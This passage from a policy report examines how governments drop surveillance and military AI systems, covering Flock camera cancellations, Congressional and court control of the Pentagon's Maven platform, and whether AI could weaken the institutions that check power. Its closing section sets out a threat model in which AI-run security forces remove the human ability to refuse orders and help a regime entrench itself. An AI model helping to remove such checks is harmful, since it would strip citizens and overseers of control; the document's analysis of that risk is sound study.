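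The Dutch successor to SyRI is harder to classify. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024), a law in force since March 2025 lets four existing partnerships combine data to fight organized crime and money laundering. Computable, a Dutch technology magazine, reports that the law requires officials to notify people whose data they exchange. The National Clients' Council, one of the groups that sued over SyRI, opposed the law.

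In a Dutch parliamentary debate, a member objected that the government could authorize automated analysis under this law by decree. The minister answered that this was very different from SyRI. The law does have a different purpose and more safeguards, so it is unfair to call it SyRI by another name. But the government has regained the power to search for patterns in linked databases, and it would take another court case to determine whether the safeguards are enough.

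Because of these rulings, police in Hesse now work under narrower rules. But when a court sets conditions for a system, a government that still wants the system can usually try to meet them.

### How hundreds of local governments dropped Flock

Flock's license plate readers are the best evidence that governments can remove surveillance systems that are in use. The company started in 2017 and had cameras in 49 states by 2026 (Stieber, 2026, *Growing number of cities getting rid of flock cameras*). More than 5,000 law enforcement agencies used them, according to *Why some cities are canceling Flock license plate reader contracts*, a summary of NPR's reporting by the campaign site Stop Flock. The blog Breached.company (2026) puts the number of cameras at about 120,000.

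Flock grew partly because police departments can let each other search their cameras, so a detective can follow a car across several counties from one screen. Each new customer makes the network more useful to the others. In Arthur's model, this is one source of lock-in.

The same sharing caused much of the opposition. Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026) links the cancellations to President Trump's immigration crackdown, and Stop Flock reports that federal agencies, including the Border Patrol, had used local data without the cities' consent. In Pflugerville, Texas, a resident obtained the search logs through a public records request. *Pflugerville Kills Flock Camera Deal After 1.6 Million Outside Searches Surface* (Petrovich, 2026) reports that the logs showed hundreds of outside agencies had been searching the city's data. The city manager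 had the lenses covered before the council voted unanimously to end the contract.

Errors and police misconduct added to the pressure. *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (Smalley, 2026) describes an audit that found Los Angeles police had investigated 161 car owners in two months because Flock wrongly flagged their cars as stolen. In Lufkin, Texas, prosecutors charged an officer with 100 felonies over misuse of Flock data.

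The Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm suing two cities over license plate readers, lists 284 local governments that canceled contracts for them between January 2025 and October 22, 2026. It leaves out governments that only paused their cameras or switched supplier, so Denver is not on the list. The total is slightly too high because Newburgh, New York, appears twice, but it is still several times the number that the campaign site DeFlock had counted earlier in the year.

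In 21 of the list's 30 entries for October, the local government ended the contract early, and in the other nine it let the contract expire or cut the funding. Many of these governments could plainly leave their contracts at little cost. In at least eight cases, a police chief or sheriff made the decision without being forced by a court, often because residents had lost trust in the system.

Some cities gave up cameras that they considered useful. Tempe, Arizona, shut down all 33 of its Flock cameras and decided not to hire another supplier, according to Centers (2026), in *Cities are kicking out Flock. The surveillance might be here to stay*. The city acknowledged that the system had helped the police. Englewood, Colorado, canceled its Flock contract and also rejected Axon's cameras. Both cities gave up this kind of surveillance altogether, which Denver and Austin did not do.

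State governments made cancellation easier. Florida barred license plate readers from state highways in August 2026, and Texas stopped state agencies from paying for Flock cameras. Smalley reports that a Texas agency had quietly spent $30 million in car insurance tax revenue on the cameras. Hewitt, Texas, ended its contract because it lost the state funding, so the city apparently did not think the cameras were worth the full price.

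The benefits of a large network can also shrink as customers leave, even for a city that likes its cameras. Richmond's mayor decided not to renew because the cameras were "less useful" now that other local governments had stopped using them. The sheriff of El Paso County, Colorado, canceled over concerns about the program's future. Arthur listed expectations of success among the causes of lock-in, and here expectations of failure seem to have weakened it.

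Flock's business has suffered. The company was worth $8.4 billion in April 2026 and had around 1,600 employees before it began cutting staff in October, according to Primack's *Flock is laying off 28% of its staff* (2026). In December it cut another 391 of its remaining 1,409 jobs, leaving about 1,000, according to ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026). The company blamed slower growth than expected and promised new protections against misuse.

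But most of Flock's network was still running. If each of the 284 governments had one police agency, only about one agency in 18 had left. Dunwoody, Georgia, kept its cameras, and Los Angeles police were still negotiating with the company in September (Lee, 2026, *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras*). Some cities were considering more of its products. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026) warned in March that proposed purchases would put the city's plate readers, fixed cameras, community video feeds and drones on one Flock platform. ABC News reports that drones are the company's fastest-growing product.

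Deletion is the weakest part of these rollbacks. Of the 30 October entries, only the one for South Windsor, Connecticut, mentions removing data. Even if the images are deleted, outside agencies that searched them earlier may have copied what they found into their own files. Residents of the city of Newburgh are also still recorded when they drive through the neighboring town, which kept its cameras.

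### Rollbacks that governments later reversed

A rollback can fail years after it seemed complete. A 2020 survey in *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) found that thirteen American cities had banned face recognition. Many of these bans were preventive, so police did not have to give up a tool they used every day. Even so, some governments relaxed their restrictions within two years.

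New Orleans banned face recognition in December 2020. In July 2022, as murders rose, the council allowed police to request its use for violent crimes. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that officers had been receiving live face recognition alerts from a private camera network, which the city's rules did not permit. In 2021, Virginia barred local police from using face recognition without the legislature's approval, but a year later it replaced that restriction with rules for using the technology.

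California banned face recognition in police body cameras for three years, and the ban expired automatically at the start of 2023. When a ban has a sunset clause, opponents of surveillance must win another vote to keep it.

Bans are also vulnerable because their benefits are hard to see. After a murder, police can point to a suspect whom face recognition might have identified, but nobody can name the people whom the ban spared a wrongful arrest.

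Britain came close to restoring a national identity system. In September 2025, Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced a digital ID scheme that was initially meant to be compulsory for proving the right to work. Andy Burnham, who had been responsible for identity cards as a junior minister in the 2000s, scrapped the plan when he took over as prime minister in July 2026. A committee of lawmakers had called it a "fiasco", according to Reuters' *Next UK prime minister Andy Burnham drops digital ID scheme* (2026).

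Dunlop and Rutter, in *Andy Burnham’s ID card surprise is very unsurprising*, note that the scheme had no budget and that technical work had not started, so Burnham acted "before the point of no return". The government remains committed to two related systems, a single login for public services and a digital wallet for official documents, as PoliticsHome's *Confusion in Whitehall over Burnham plan to scrap digital ID* reported. Both have ordinary uses, and neither amounts to a national identity register. But a future government that wanted one could start with far more of the technology in place than Parliament had in 2006.

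### What made success more likely?

Redden and colleagues offer the broadest evidence on this question. They found 61 automated systems that governments in North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand had paused, canceled or banned, 32 of them in policing and law. Most of these decisions had several causes. Doubts about whether a system worked contributed to 31 of them, criticism or protest from civil society to 26, critical media investigations to 24 and legal action to 19.

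Half of the systems, 31 in all, were already in use when governments stopped them. A government review or legal challenge ended 18 of those. Such challenges can take a long time. Australia's "robodebt" system, which wrongly accused thousands of people of owing money to the welfare office, ran for nearly four years despite official reviews and press coverage.

These counts show how cancellations happen but not what causes them, because Redden and colleagues did not study comparable systems that survived. If journalists had criticized just as many of the surviving systems, bad press would explain little about the cancellations. A comparison group would be hard to assemble because most governments do not publish a list of the automated systems they use.

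The seven cases in the table suggest that the most important condition for dismantling a system is that it was little used. Britain's register covered only 15,000 people, only four local authorities had used SyRI, and soldiers did not depend on Future Combat Systems. In 2012, the NSA used fewer than 300 phone numbers to start searches of its bulk records, a tiny fraction of the number of targets under Section 702. The German ruling also fits, since Hamburg lost a power it had not used, while Hesse kept a narrower version of one it used heavily.

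Low use and weak results often occur together, so the two are difficult to separate. An agency rarely uses a tool that doesn't help it, and judges or ministers risk less by removing such a tool. Tempe is useful evidence because it gave up cameras that it said had worked.

Disclosure seems close to necessary for ending a secret system, but it is not enough. The EU's retention rules were public, and national governments kept them anyway. The right to sue mattered most for the phone records and SyRI, where the people affected could not have learned from the government that officials had searched their data. A change of government was decisive in Britain, where the incoming parties had already promised to abolish the register.

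Local contracts made it possible for towns to remove Flock's cameras. A council can end a contract without persuading a national legislature, and its members regularly meet the people whose cars the cameras record. It can also see what happened in nearby towns that removed theirs. But a later council or a state government can bring the cameras back.

Six of the seven cases were included because a rollback at least partly succeeded, and the list of 61 contains only systems that governments stopped or banned, so neither group shows how often attempts fail. Most of the systems also predate modern AI. Flock's cameras rely on image recognition, but the phone records and the identity register were essentially databases. A language model that dozens of offices have built into their work may be harder to remove.

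None of the seven was a command system in use during a war. The Pentagon removed Claude during a war, but it replaced the model and kept the function. The Maven Smart System, with more than 100,000 users and a record that commanders praise, has few of the features that made these rollbacks easier. It has no local contracts, and people abroad whom it helps target would have great difficulty suing in an American court. A new president could order its removal, as Gates ended Future Combat Systems, but would first have to decide how its users should do their work without it.

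## What can legislatures and courts do about military AI, and where does their power fail?

Congress can restrict the Maven Smart System without waiting for a new president. It can refuse to fund the platform, ban some of its uses, demand reports, question the officials who run it and order audits. Courts can stop illegal uses if someone is able to sue. So far, Congress has mostly used its powers over military AI to ask for plans and information.

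### How the budget can stop a program

The US Constitution bars Congress from funding the army for more than two years at a time, and in practice Congress votes on military spending every year. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) sets policy and the amounts the Pentagon may spend, and a separate appropriations act supplies the money. The five-year plan that is to include Maven doesn't bind Congress.

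Funding is the one area where Congress can stop a military AI system by not acting. Either chamber can block the money by withholding its vote, whereas a ban requires a new law, and if the president vetoes it, two-thirds of each chamber must vote to override. But neither chamber will reject the whole defense budget over one system. The Pentagon's 2027 request came to $1.07 trillion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, and the $1.5 billion to expand Maven is about one dollar in 700. To cut that money, someone on a committee has to pick out the line and reduce it, and a majority has to leave the cut in place.

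In 2022, the lack of a federal budget held up the transfer of parts of Project Maven to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. The move was under way when the fiscal year began on October 1, but Congress had not agreed on a budget. It instead passed a continuing resolution, a stopgap that kept spending level until mid-December and provided no money for the move. Margaret Palmieri, the office's deputy chief, called this "the one thing that has prevented the whole transition", Demarest reported.

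The lack of an appropriation constrained even Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI project. But Congress had made no decision about Maven, and the stopgap funding did not end it. A stopgap generally keeps existing programs at last year's level and blocks new ones, which favors programs already running. In fiscal 2025 the military operated on stopgap funding for the whole year for the first time.

The 2027 request for Maven has run into the same delays. Fiscal 2027 began on October 1, 2026, but the Senate's defense spending bill was still a draft in mid-November (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026), and Congress does not seem to have settled the Maven request by early December. For 2027, the Pentagon asked for more than $2 billion for the budget line that covers Maven and related command software, including the $1.5 billion to expand Maven. Under a stopgap, that line would normally stay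 near its 2026 level of about $240 million.

The Marine Corps widened its access to Maven on October 1 even though there was no full-year defense budget. The services can often buy software licenses from their general operating funds, and the Pentagon can shift some money between accounts, so cutting one budget line would slow Maven but not stop it. To stop it, Congress would have to ban the use of money from any account to pay for the platform.

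Congress also gives up some control when it approves money outside the annual bills. The White House wanted another $350 billion for defense as mandatory spending, which doesn't need a new appropriation each year. The authorization bill released in December left that money out, according to Carter (2026), in *What's in the $1.15 trillion National Defense Authorization Act?* Senate appropriators also moved nearly $69 billion from one-time to annual funding, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*. They did this to give manufacturers steadier orders, but it also lets Congress reconsider the spending each year.

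Legislators can use the same powers to keep a system the military wants to retire. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) extends a ban on retiring F-22 fighters and limits the retirement of E-3 radar planes. Members of Congress often defend equipment that brings jobs to their districts. If Maven supported enough jobs, it could gain the same protection.

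### What the 2026 defense act requires

Congress passes an NDAA every year, so members attach measures to it that might not pass alone. The House's December text includes a water-resources act and a forestry act. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) counts nearly two dozen provisions on AI in the fiscal 2026 act, which President Trump signed in December 2025. Many are meant to speed up adoption. The table lists some that give Congress a degree of control.

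| Subject | What the act does | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Joint command and control | Limits funds until the defense secretary provides a framework for guiding investment and measuring progress | Until the framework arrives |
| AI models in use | Orders common standards, then an assessment of every major system | Standards by June 2027, assessments by January 2028 |
| Advanced AI | Creates a committee of senior officials to write policy, including on human decision-making | Report by January 31, 2027 |
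| Autonomous weapons | Makes the Pentagon tell Congress when it waives its own rules | Within 30 days of each waiver |
| Foreign AI | Bans DeepSeek and other AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with case-by-case waivers | In force |

The limit on command-and-control funds is probably the strongest of these, because officials lose funding if they don't answer. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes it in one sentence, as a limit on the joint initiative to connect the military's forces. Feinberg wants AI-enabled decision-making, along with Maven, to be the center of that initiative.

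The other duties are easier to satisfy on paper. The act requires an assessment of AI models but sets no minimum level of performance. The first assessments are not due until two years after the act passed, while the military replaced Claude in seven months. A "major" system is one with at least 500 users a year, which covers Maven but could miss a powerful model that only a few specialists use.

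The committee on advanced AI has no staff or budget of its own. The act required the Pentagon to set it up by April 1, 2026, but Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by June 30 that it existed, though the Pentagon was not required to announce it. They note that even one or two members of Congress who keep asking can make a difference, and that Senator Jim Banks had requested a briefing in March.

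### Directive 3000.09

The main US rules on autonomous weapons are in a Pentagon policy document, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), first issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It says commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. An officer can study an area, decide to send in a weapon and then let it choose its targets.

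Senior officials have to review most such weapons twice. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a design before formal development. Before the weapon goes into use, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman review it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition. The deputy defense secretary can waive these reviews for an urgent military need.

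Outsiders have little way to check whether the reviews happen. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson, asked about particular weapons, said the department could not comment. Congress has since required the Pentagon to give it more information. A law for fiscal 2024 requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive, and one for 2025 requires yearly reports on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys. The 2026 act added the notices about waivers, but the Pentagon doesn't have to send another when it extends a waiver beyond the expected date.

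The directive also leaves out most of what Maven does, because it covers weapons and not the software that helps officers decide what to strike. The House Armed Services Committee wants to extend it to AI used for planning operations, developing targets and recommending attacks. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called this a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. He said the many specialists on a conventional planning staff check one another's work, whereas nobody can fully trace how an AI model reached its plan.

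The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its June 2026 draft of the fiscal 2027 act. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the draft would write the directive's review process into law. People would have to be able to step in and shut systems down, and the systems would have to record how they selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to log failures and near misses. AI could never decide to launch a nuclear weapon, though it could still help pick nuclear targets. Another provision would require the Pentagon to study whether AI is eroding soldiers' essential skills, which could supply the missing evidence on how well a targeting staff works without its software.

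The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. It would give officials a year to update the directive and require them to identify which commander is responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending each use of force.

Rules like these depend on people who can test the systems. The Senate draft gives that job to the Pentagon's office for operational testing, but the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. If Congress passes the rules and accepts the cut, the office will have to test more systems with far fewer people.

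The two chambers had not fully agreed on December 8, when each released a new version of the 2027 act, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). The weapons rules could still change or disappear before the act becomes law.

Without waiting for Congress, Trump ordered the Pentagon on June 5 to rewrite the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year. Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth how the Pentagon would protect Americans and allies from mistakes in a "compressed" rewrite, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Some revision was reasonable. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for an update because people still disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. It is unclear whether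 the Pentagon met the deadline. If it did, the armed services committees should have received a briefing by early October.

### Hearings, confirmations and audits

The Pentagon can ignore a letter like Gallego's without penalty. A committee can issue a subpoena, but the majority party normally controls that decision. Congress can also make delay inconvenient. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) notes that the Senate's draft restricts some officials' travel until they meet set objectives.

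Senators have more leverage when they vote on nominations. The defense secretary, the under secretaries and the generals and admirals who lead major commands need Senate confirmation. At a confirmation hearing, senators can ask a nominee to promise, for example, that a person will review every target. The promise isn't legally binding, but the official will later have to ask the same committee for money.

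Hegseth wants to create an Autonomous Warfare Command to run the military's scattered drone programs, and the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by January 7, 2027. Senators could use the commander's confirmation hearing to ask about the missing version of Directive 3000.09. But blocking nominees doesn't always change policy. In 2023 Senator Tommy Tuberville held up more than 400 military promotions for months over the Pentagon's abortion travel policy, then gave up without changing the policy.

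Auditors can uncover facts that a hearing can't. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, found in 2023 that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance for buying AI. GAO can recommend changes but cannot order them. The Pentagon's own inspector general can also conduct audits, but the defense secretary can legally block any that would touch sensitive operational plans or intelligence, as an audit of Maven probably would. The secretary must then explain the decision to Congress. In January 2025 Trump fired the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general. A federal judge later ruled the firings unlawful but did not reinstate them.

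Congress has few experts of its own to evaluate the technical information it receives. In 1995 it closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had about 140 staff. GAO has since built up a science and technology team, but it has to cover everything from vaccines to satellites. An armed services committee may get a thorough report on how a targeting model performed and have nobody who can tell whether the test was any good.

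### Secrecy and policy by memo

When DefenseScoop asked how Maven's change of status would affect commands using it in operations, the Pentagon declined to answer, citing "operational security", the need to keep information from an enemy who could use it. Most of the 11 combatant commands said little or referred the questions to the Pentagon, as did Palantir.

Some of this secrecy is justified, because an enemy who knew which vehicles Maven tends to miss could use them to avoid detection. But disclosing a budget, a testing standard or the name of the responsible office would rarely help an enemy. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that if the Pentagon were so worried about security, it would not post daily videos of its strikes on Iran.

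Journalists were refused answers, but members of Congress's defense and intelligence committees regularly get classified ones. They can't repeat what they hear, so a member who learns that a system makes too many mistakes can't use the error rate to persuade colleagues or voters. Many other members have no aide with the clearance to study the material for them.

The Pentagon can also make large decisions before Congress has anything to vote on. Feinberg ordered Maven's new status and Hegseth ordered the "any lawful use" clause, both by memo. In January 2026, Hegseth wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A month earlier, Congress had ordered the Pentagon to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down against the security risks when it sets requirements for contractors.

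The Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command would be a new combatant command, which requires an act of Congress, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Under the memo, dated November 30, officials are to consult Congress by the end of December. If no law follows, according to the memo, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The Pentagon could then have much of the command running by its target date of October 2027, and Congress would be voting on whether to break up an existing organization. Congress may well agree to the command, since the Senate committee had itself proposed a similar one, but it would be harder to refuse once the command was running.

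### Why courts rarely rule on military AI

A court can hear a case only if the person suing has suffered a concrete harm that the court could remedy. People under AI surveillance seldom know it, so they struggle to prove harm, which is why the early challenge to Section 702 failed. Members of Congress usually can't sue either. In 1997 the Supreme Court ruled that six members could not challenge a law solely on the ground that it weakened Congress's power. Anthropic could sue because it had lost contracts. Suppliers are therefore often best placed to sue over military AI, but their complaint is about lost business.

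Even people with an obvious injury may not get a ruling. In 2012 a US drone strike in Yemen killed two men of the bin Ali Jaber family, one a preacher who had spoken out against al-Qaeda. Their relatives asked an American court to declare the strike unlawful. In 2017 the D.C. Circuit rejected the case, ruling that judges may not second-guess such military decisions, which belong to the president and Congress. Judge Janice Rogers Brown agreed that precedent required this result, but wrote in a separate opinion that congressional oversight "is a joke".

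Judges also tend to trust the military's account of what it needs. In 2008 the Supreme Court lifted two limits that lower courts had placed on the Navy's use of sonar in training to protect whales. It gave great weight to senior officers' statements about readiness. Judges have good reason for this restraint, since they know little about fighting a war and could get people killed by wrongly disabling a targeting system. But the officers who give the evidence also want to keep the system.

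### Germany's parliament votes on contracts

Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, takes part much earlier. It must approve sending armed forces into an operation abroad before the government deploys them, and these mandates usually last a year. The defense ministry has also long had to bring contracts worth more than €25 million to the Bundestag's budget committee before signing them. In the United States, Congress approves a budget line and the Pentagon then chooses the contract. Under the German practice, the committee would have voted on a deal the size of the Army's $480 million Maven contract.

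The Bundestag delayed armed drones for years in this way. Germany leased Israeli Heron TP drones without missiles in 2018 because the Social Democrats, a governing party, wanted a public debate first. In December 2020 the party again refused to arm the drones. The committees approved the missiles in April 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A coalition partner can say no from inside the government, so it has more power than an American opposition party. But when the governing parties agree, the Bundestag rarely stops them. It also would not have to vote on a software update that adds a new function to a platform, unless the update came with a large enough contract.

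German courts were also more willing to examine drone strikes. Members of the bin Ali Jaber family sued the German government because the United States relays drone signals through its Ramstein air base in Germany. In July 2025 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled against them, but only after considering the substance of their case. It accepted that Germany has a duty to protect people abroad in some circumstances.

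European Union law adds little here. The EU's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether a government or a company runs them. If a German state's police and the German army bought the same platform, the act could cover the police version but not the army's. The EU treaties leave national security to each member state, and a national parliament could still write its own rules for the army.

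### Should companies set limits on military AI?

No American statute bans fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09 at any time. An "any lawful use" clause therefore places few limits on them. Supporters of limits like Anthropic's see them as a needed check until Congress acts. A supplier also knows its model's weaknesses, and it can add a limit to a contract in weeks.

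Toh and Mullins recount that Emil Michael objected that the military's rules should not be "in the hands of one private company". Nobody elected Anthropic's managers, voters usually can't read the contracts, and a company can drop a limit when it needs the business. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the talks. A company's limits also apply only to that supplier, so the Pentagon could turn to others.

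Michael is right that a company is a poor substitute for a legislature, but Congress had not voted on the rule he was defending, which came from Hegseth's memo. A law would better answer his objection, and the Senate's draft would turn part of Anthropic's position into law. The draft does much less about domestic surveillance, the company's other concern, because its protections are less specific than those in several rival bills.

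The government also sets policy through contracts. Trump's June memorandum directs agencies to write contracts that stop vendors from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval, according to Small Wars Journal. It also directs them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the administration's AI policies, according to the law firm Crowell's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. The first rule makes sense, because no army can rely on software that a vendor may switch off. The second could discourage vendors from raising legal concerns. Agencies can make exceptions for up to a year, but they report them to two White House advisers, not to Congress.

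Toh and Mullins think both sides overlook a deeper problem. As long as the military rents its most important software, it has limited ability to inspect or control that software, whoever writes the rules. They want the government to rebuild its own expertise, and accept that this would be slower and more expensive at first.

### The Congress that meets in January 2027

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and take control in January. They will then decide which hearings to hold and which subpoenas to issue, so the Pentagon will find it harder to ignore questions like Gallego's. Jack Reed and Chris Coons, whose bill became the basis of the Senate's weapons rules, would normally chair the committee and subcommittee where they are now the senior Democrats. If the 2027 act leaves out the rules, the two senators can put them in the next one.

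Several duties in the 2026 act also fall due in 2027, starting with the report on advanced AI on January 31. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) called in October for limits in the 2027 act, and a Democratic majority is likely to be more receptive to those limits.

Trump can veto any limits Congress passes on military AI. Congress can attach them to a defense bill that he needs, and it overrode his veto of a defense bill in January 2021. But an override takes many Republican votes, and Republicans are more likely to support rules on human control than a ban on a system that commanders praise.

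Few Democrats seem to want such a ban either. The Senate text based on Reed and Coons's bill urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous systems and AI. The new majority will probably demand more testing and more answers about Maven while continuing to fund it. If the 2027 spending bill is still unfinished when the new majority takes over, it will also decide how much of the $1.5 billion to approve.

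## Could AI weaken the institutions that would have to order a rollback?

Congress can restrict the Maven Smart System only if voters choose its members freely, its members can find out what the system does, and officials obey the laws it passes. Some researchers worry that AI could weaken all three conditions. A country's institutions could then be unable to remove a system that most of its people want removed.

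This worry combines three increasingly strong claims. The first is that AI surveillance deters opposition, so fewer people demand change. The second is that automating the police and armed forces would remove an old check on rulers, the ability of soldiers and officials to refuse orders. The third is that a regime could use AI to hold power indefinitely. Economists have measured deterrence in China, but the second claim relies on history and reasoning, and the third is almost entirely theoretical.

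### Face recognition and unrest in China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested whether face recognition helps the Chinese government control unrest. They collected news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020, and almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They identified 7,837 Chinese companies that make face recognition software and searched the contracts for them. Only 1,095 had won a contract from the police or another security agency. In one such contract in 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

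Local police bought more of this software after unrest. When an area had about 18 more events in a quarter (one standard deviation), police AI contracts there rose by roughly 0.7 in the next quarter (0.2 standard deviations). Purchases had barely increased before the unrest, so police were probably reacting to it.

It was harder to find out whether the software reduced later unrest. Police buy the most AI where they have the most trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if AI causes protests. The researchers therefore used the weather, which police can't choose. On days when unrest broke out elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder helped predict whether an area would have unrest too. The researchers could then compare how much unrest occurred in areas with more and less police AI when the weather favored it.

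In an area with an average amount of police AI, a one-standard-deviation rise in favorable weather increased unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. In an area with one standard deviation more AI, the increase was 0.69, about a quarter less. The reduction was more than half where police had bought a lot of both AI and high-resolution cameras. Cameras without AI made no clear difference. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, also made no clear difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run local governments.

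The study also found that companies winning a police contract after unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of nearly half. They also became more likely to export, so governments elsewhere can buy the technology. MIT's *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* describes this as a cycle in which AI quells dissent and boosts innovation.

The evidence has several weaknesses. In two of the four versions of the main test, the effect of AI alone was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Police did not buy AI at random, so other differences between the areas could explain part of the result. The Chinese state also controls the country's media, which may distort the record of events, although the researchers got similar results for more and less sensitive kinds of events. They do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

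The study therefore gives moderately good evidence that AI can reduce unrest in one autocracy. It provides little evidence about soldiers or police refusing orders, but it found that a year after buying AI, police departments hired fewer people, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is relevant because patrol officers are the ones who would have to confront a crowd.

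### Does surveillance deter opposition in a democracy?

China's experience may not carry over to a democracy, because its ruling party controls the police, the courts and most of the press. Sania and colleagues found that features that enable authoritarian practices also appear in democratic countries' systems, but they needn't have the same effects there. An American police department with the same software would still have to answer to judges and a city council.

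Surveillance seems to change some behavior in democracies. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics had dropped sharply after Edward Snowden's disclosures, apparently because people became more careful about what they read. But Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records two years after those disclosures, so the surveillance did not prevent a successful campaign against it.

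The campaigns against Flock's license plate readers also suggest that surveillance does not strongly deter opposition in American towns. Residents organized against cameras that were recording their own cars, and 284 local governments ended their contracts. Strong deterrence should have made these campaigns much harder to start.

Some people who objected may still have stayed silent. An immigrant who fears deportation has good reason to object to federal searches of license plate data, but also to avoid speaking at a council meeting. Citizens spoke up in enough places to end many contracts, but a system aimed at a small, unpopular group might not provoke the same reaction.

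Voters who are afraid to protest can still cast a secret ballot, an option the people in the Chinese study did not have. But they can only act on what they know. They learned about the phone-record program because Snowden leaked documents to journalists. A potential source who expects the government to trace phone calls and car journeys may decide not to leak. Nobody can count the leaks that never happened, so deterrence could be doing more harm than is visible.

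### Why governments need people who can refuse

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that governments treat people reasonably well partly because they need them. A state needs citizens to pay taxes, do its work and serve in its army. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens' taxes, and the paper uses them as an example of what can happen when that need weakens. Its argument about police, intelligence services and armed forces has six steps:

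1. A government keeps power through its security forces.
2. The members of those forces come from the population. If the government harms that population too much, they may overthrow it or let someone else do so.
3. Whole units, or individuals within them, can also refuse particular orders.
4. The public can protest or revolt as a last resort.
5. AI could take over much of the security forces' work and help a government predict and stop unrest.
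6. A government with such forces would have less reason to care what its staff or its citizens will accept.

Events in South Korea support the argument that human forces can hold back from carrying out a leader's orders. On December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Commanders later testified that they had been ordered to drag lawmakers out but had held back. The 190 lawmakers who reached the chamber voted unanimously to end martial law. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April and credited the vote partly to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders halfheartedly.

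Refusing an order doesn't always stop it. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The Chinese government replaced him, sent the army in anyway and later imprisoned him. One refusal can stop an order only if others join in or the government has no replacement ready.

The step about automation is the least certain. An army in 2026 still needs large numbers of people to drive, repair, supply and guard things, and officers still choose among the options Maven offers. Kulveit and colleagues make an argument about where AI is heading but do not measure how far it has gone. The check could still weaken long before anyone builds an army without soldiers, because software can reduce the number of people an order has to pass through.

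Suppose, with invented numbers, that each member of a targeting staff independently has a one in 1,000 chance of refusing or reporting an unlawful order. The chance that at least one person will do so is 86% in a staff of 2,000, like the one from the 2003 Iraq war, but 2% in a staff of 20, like the cells that used Maven in exercises.

Real people influence one another, so these figures only illustrate the direction of the effect. Members of the smaller staff may also understand more of what is going on, because they see the whole process on one screen. Maven has more than 100,000 users, so many people can see at least some of what the military does with it.

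The number of people needed to run a government could fall even if nobody wants a dictatorship. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to adopt AI because rivals are doing so, because it is cheaper than officials and because it gives leaders more control. They add that AI systems, if successfully controlled, would not "challenge authority based on personal convictions". Elections and legislatures could continue but matter less, as politicians rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law says.

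Leaders sometimes have a good reason to want more obedient officials. When voters elect a government to change a policy, they expect civil servants to carry out the change rather than stall, as some Pentagon staff did over Claude. Officials' freedom to refuse illegal orders protects democracy, but they can obstruct democracy if they also refuse lawful orders they dislike.

### Would American troops refuse an unlawful order?

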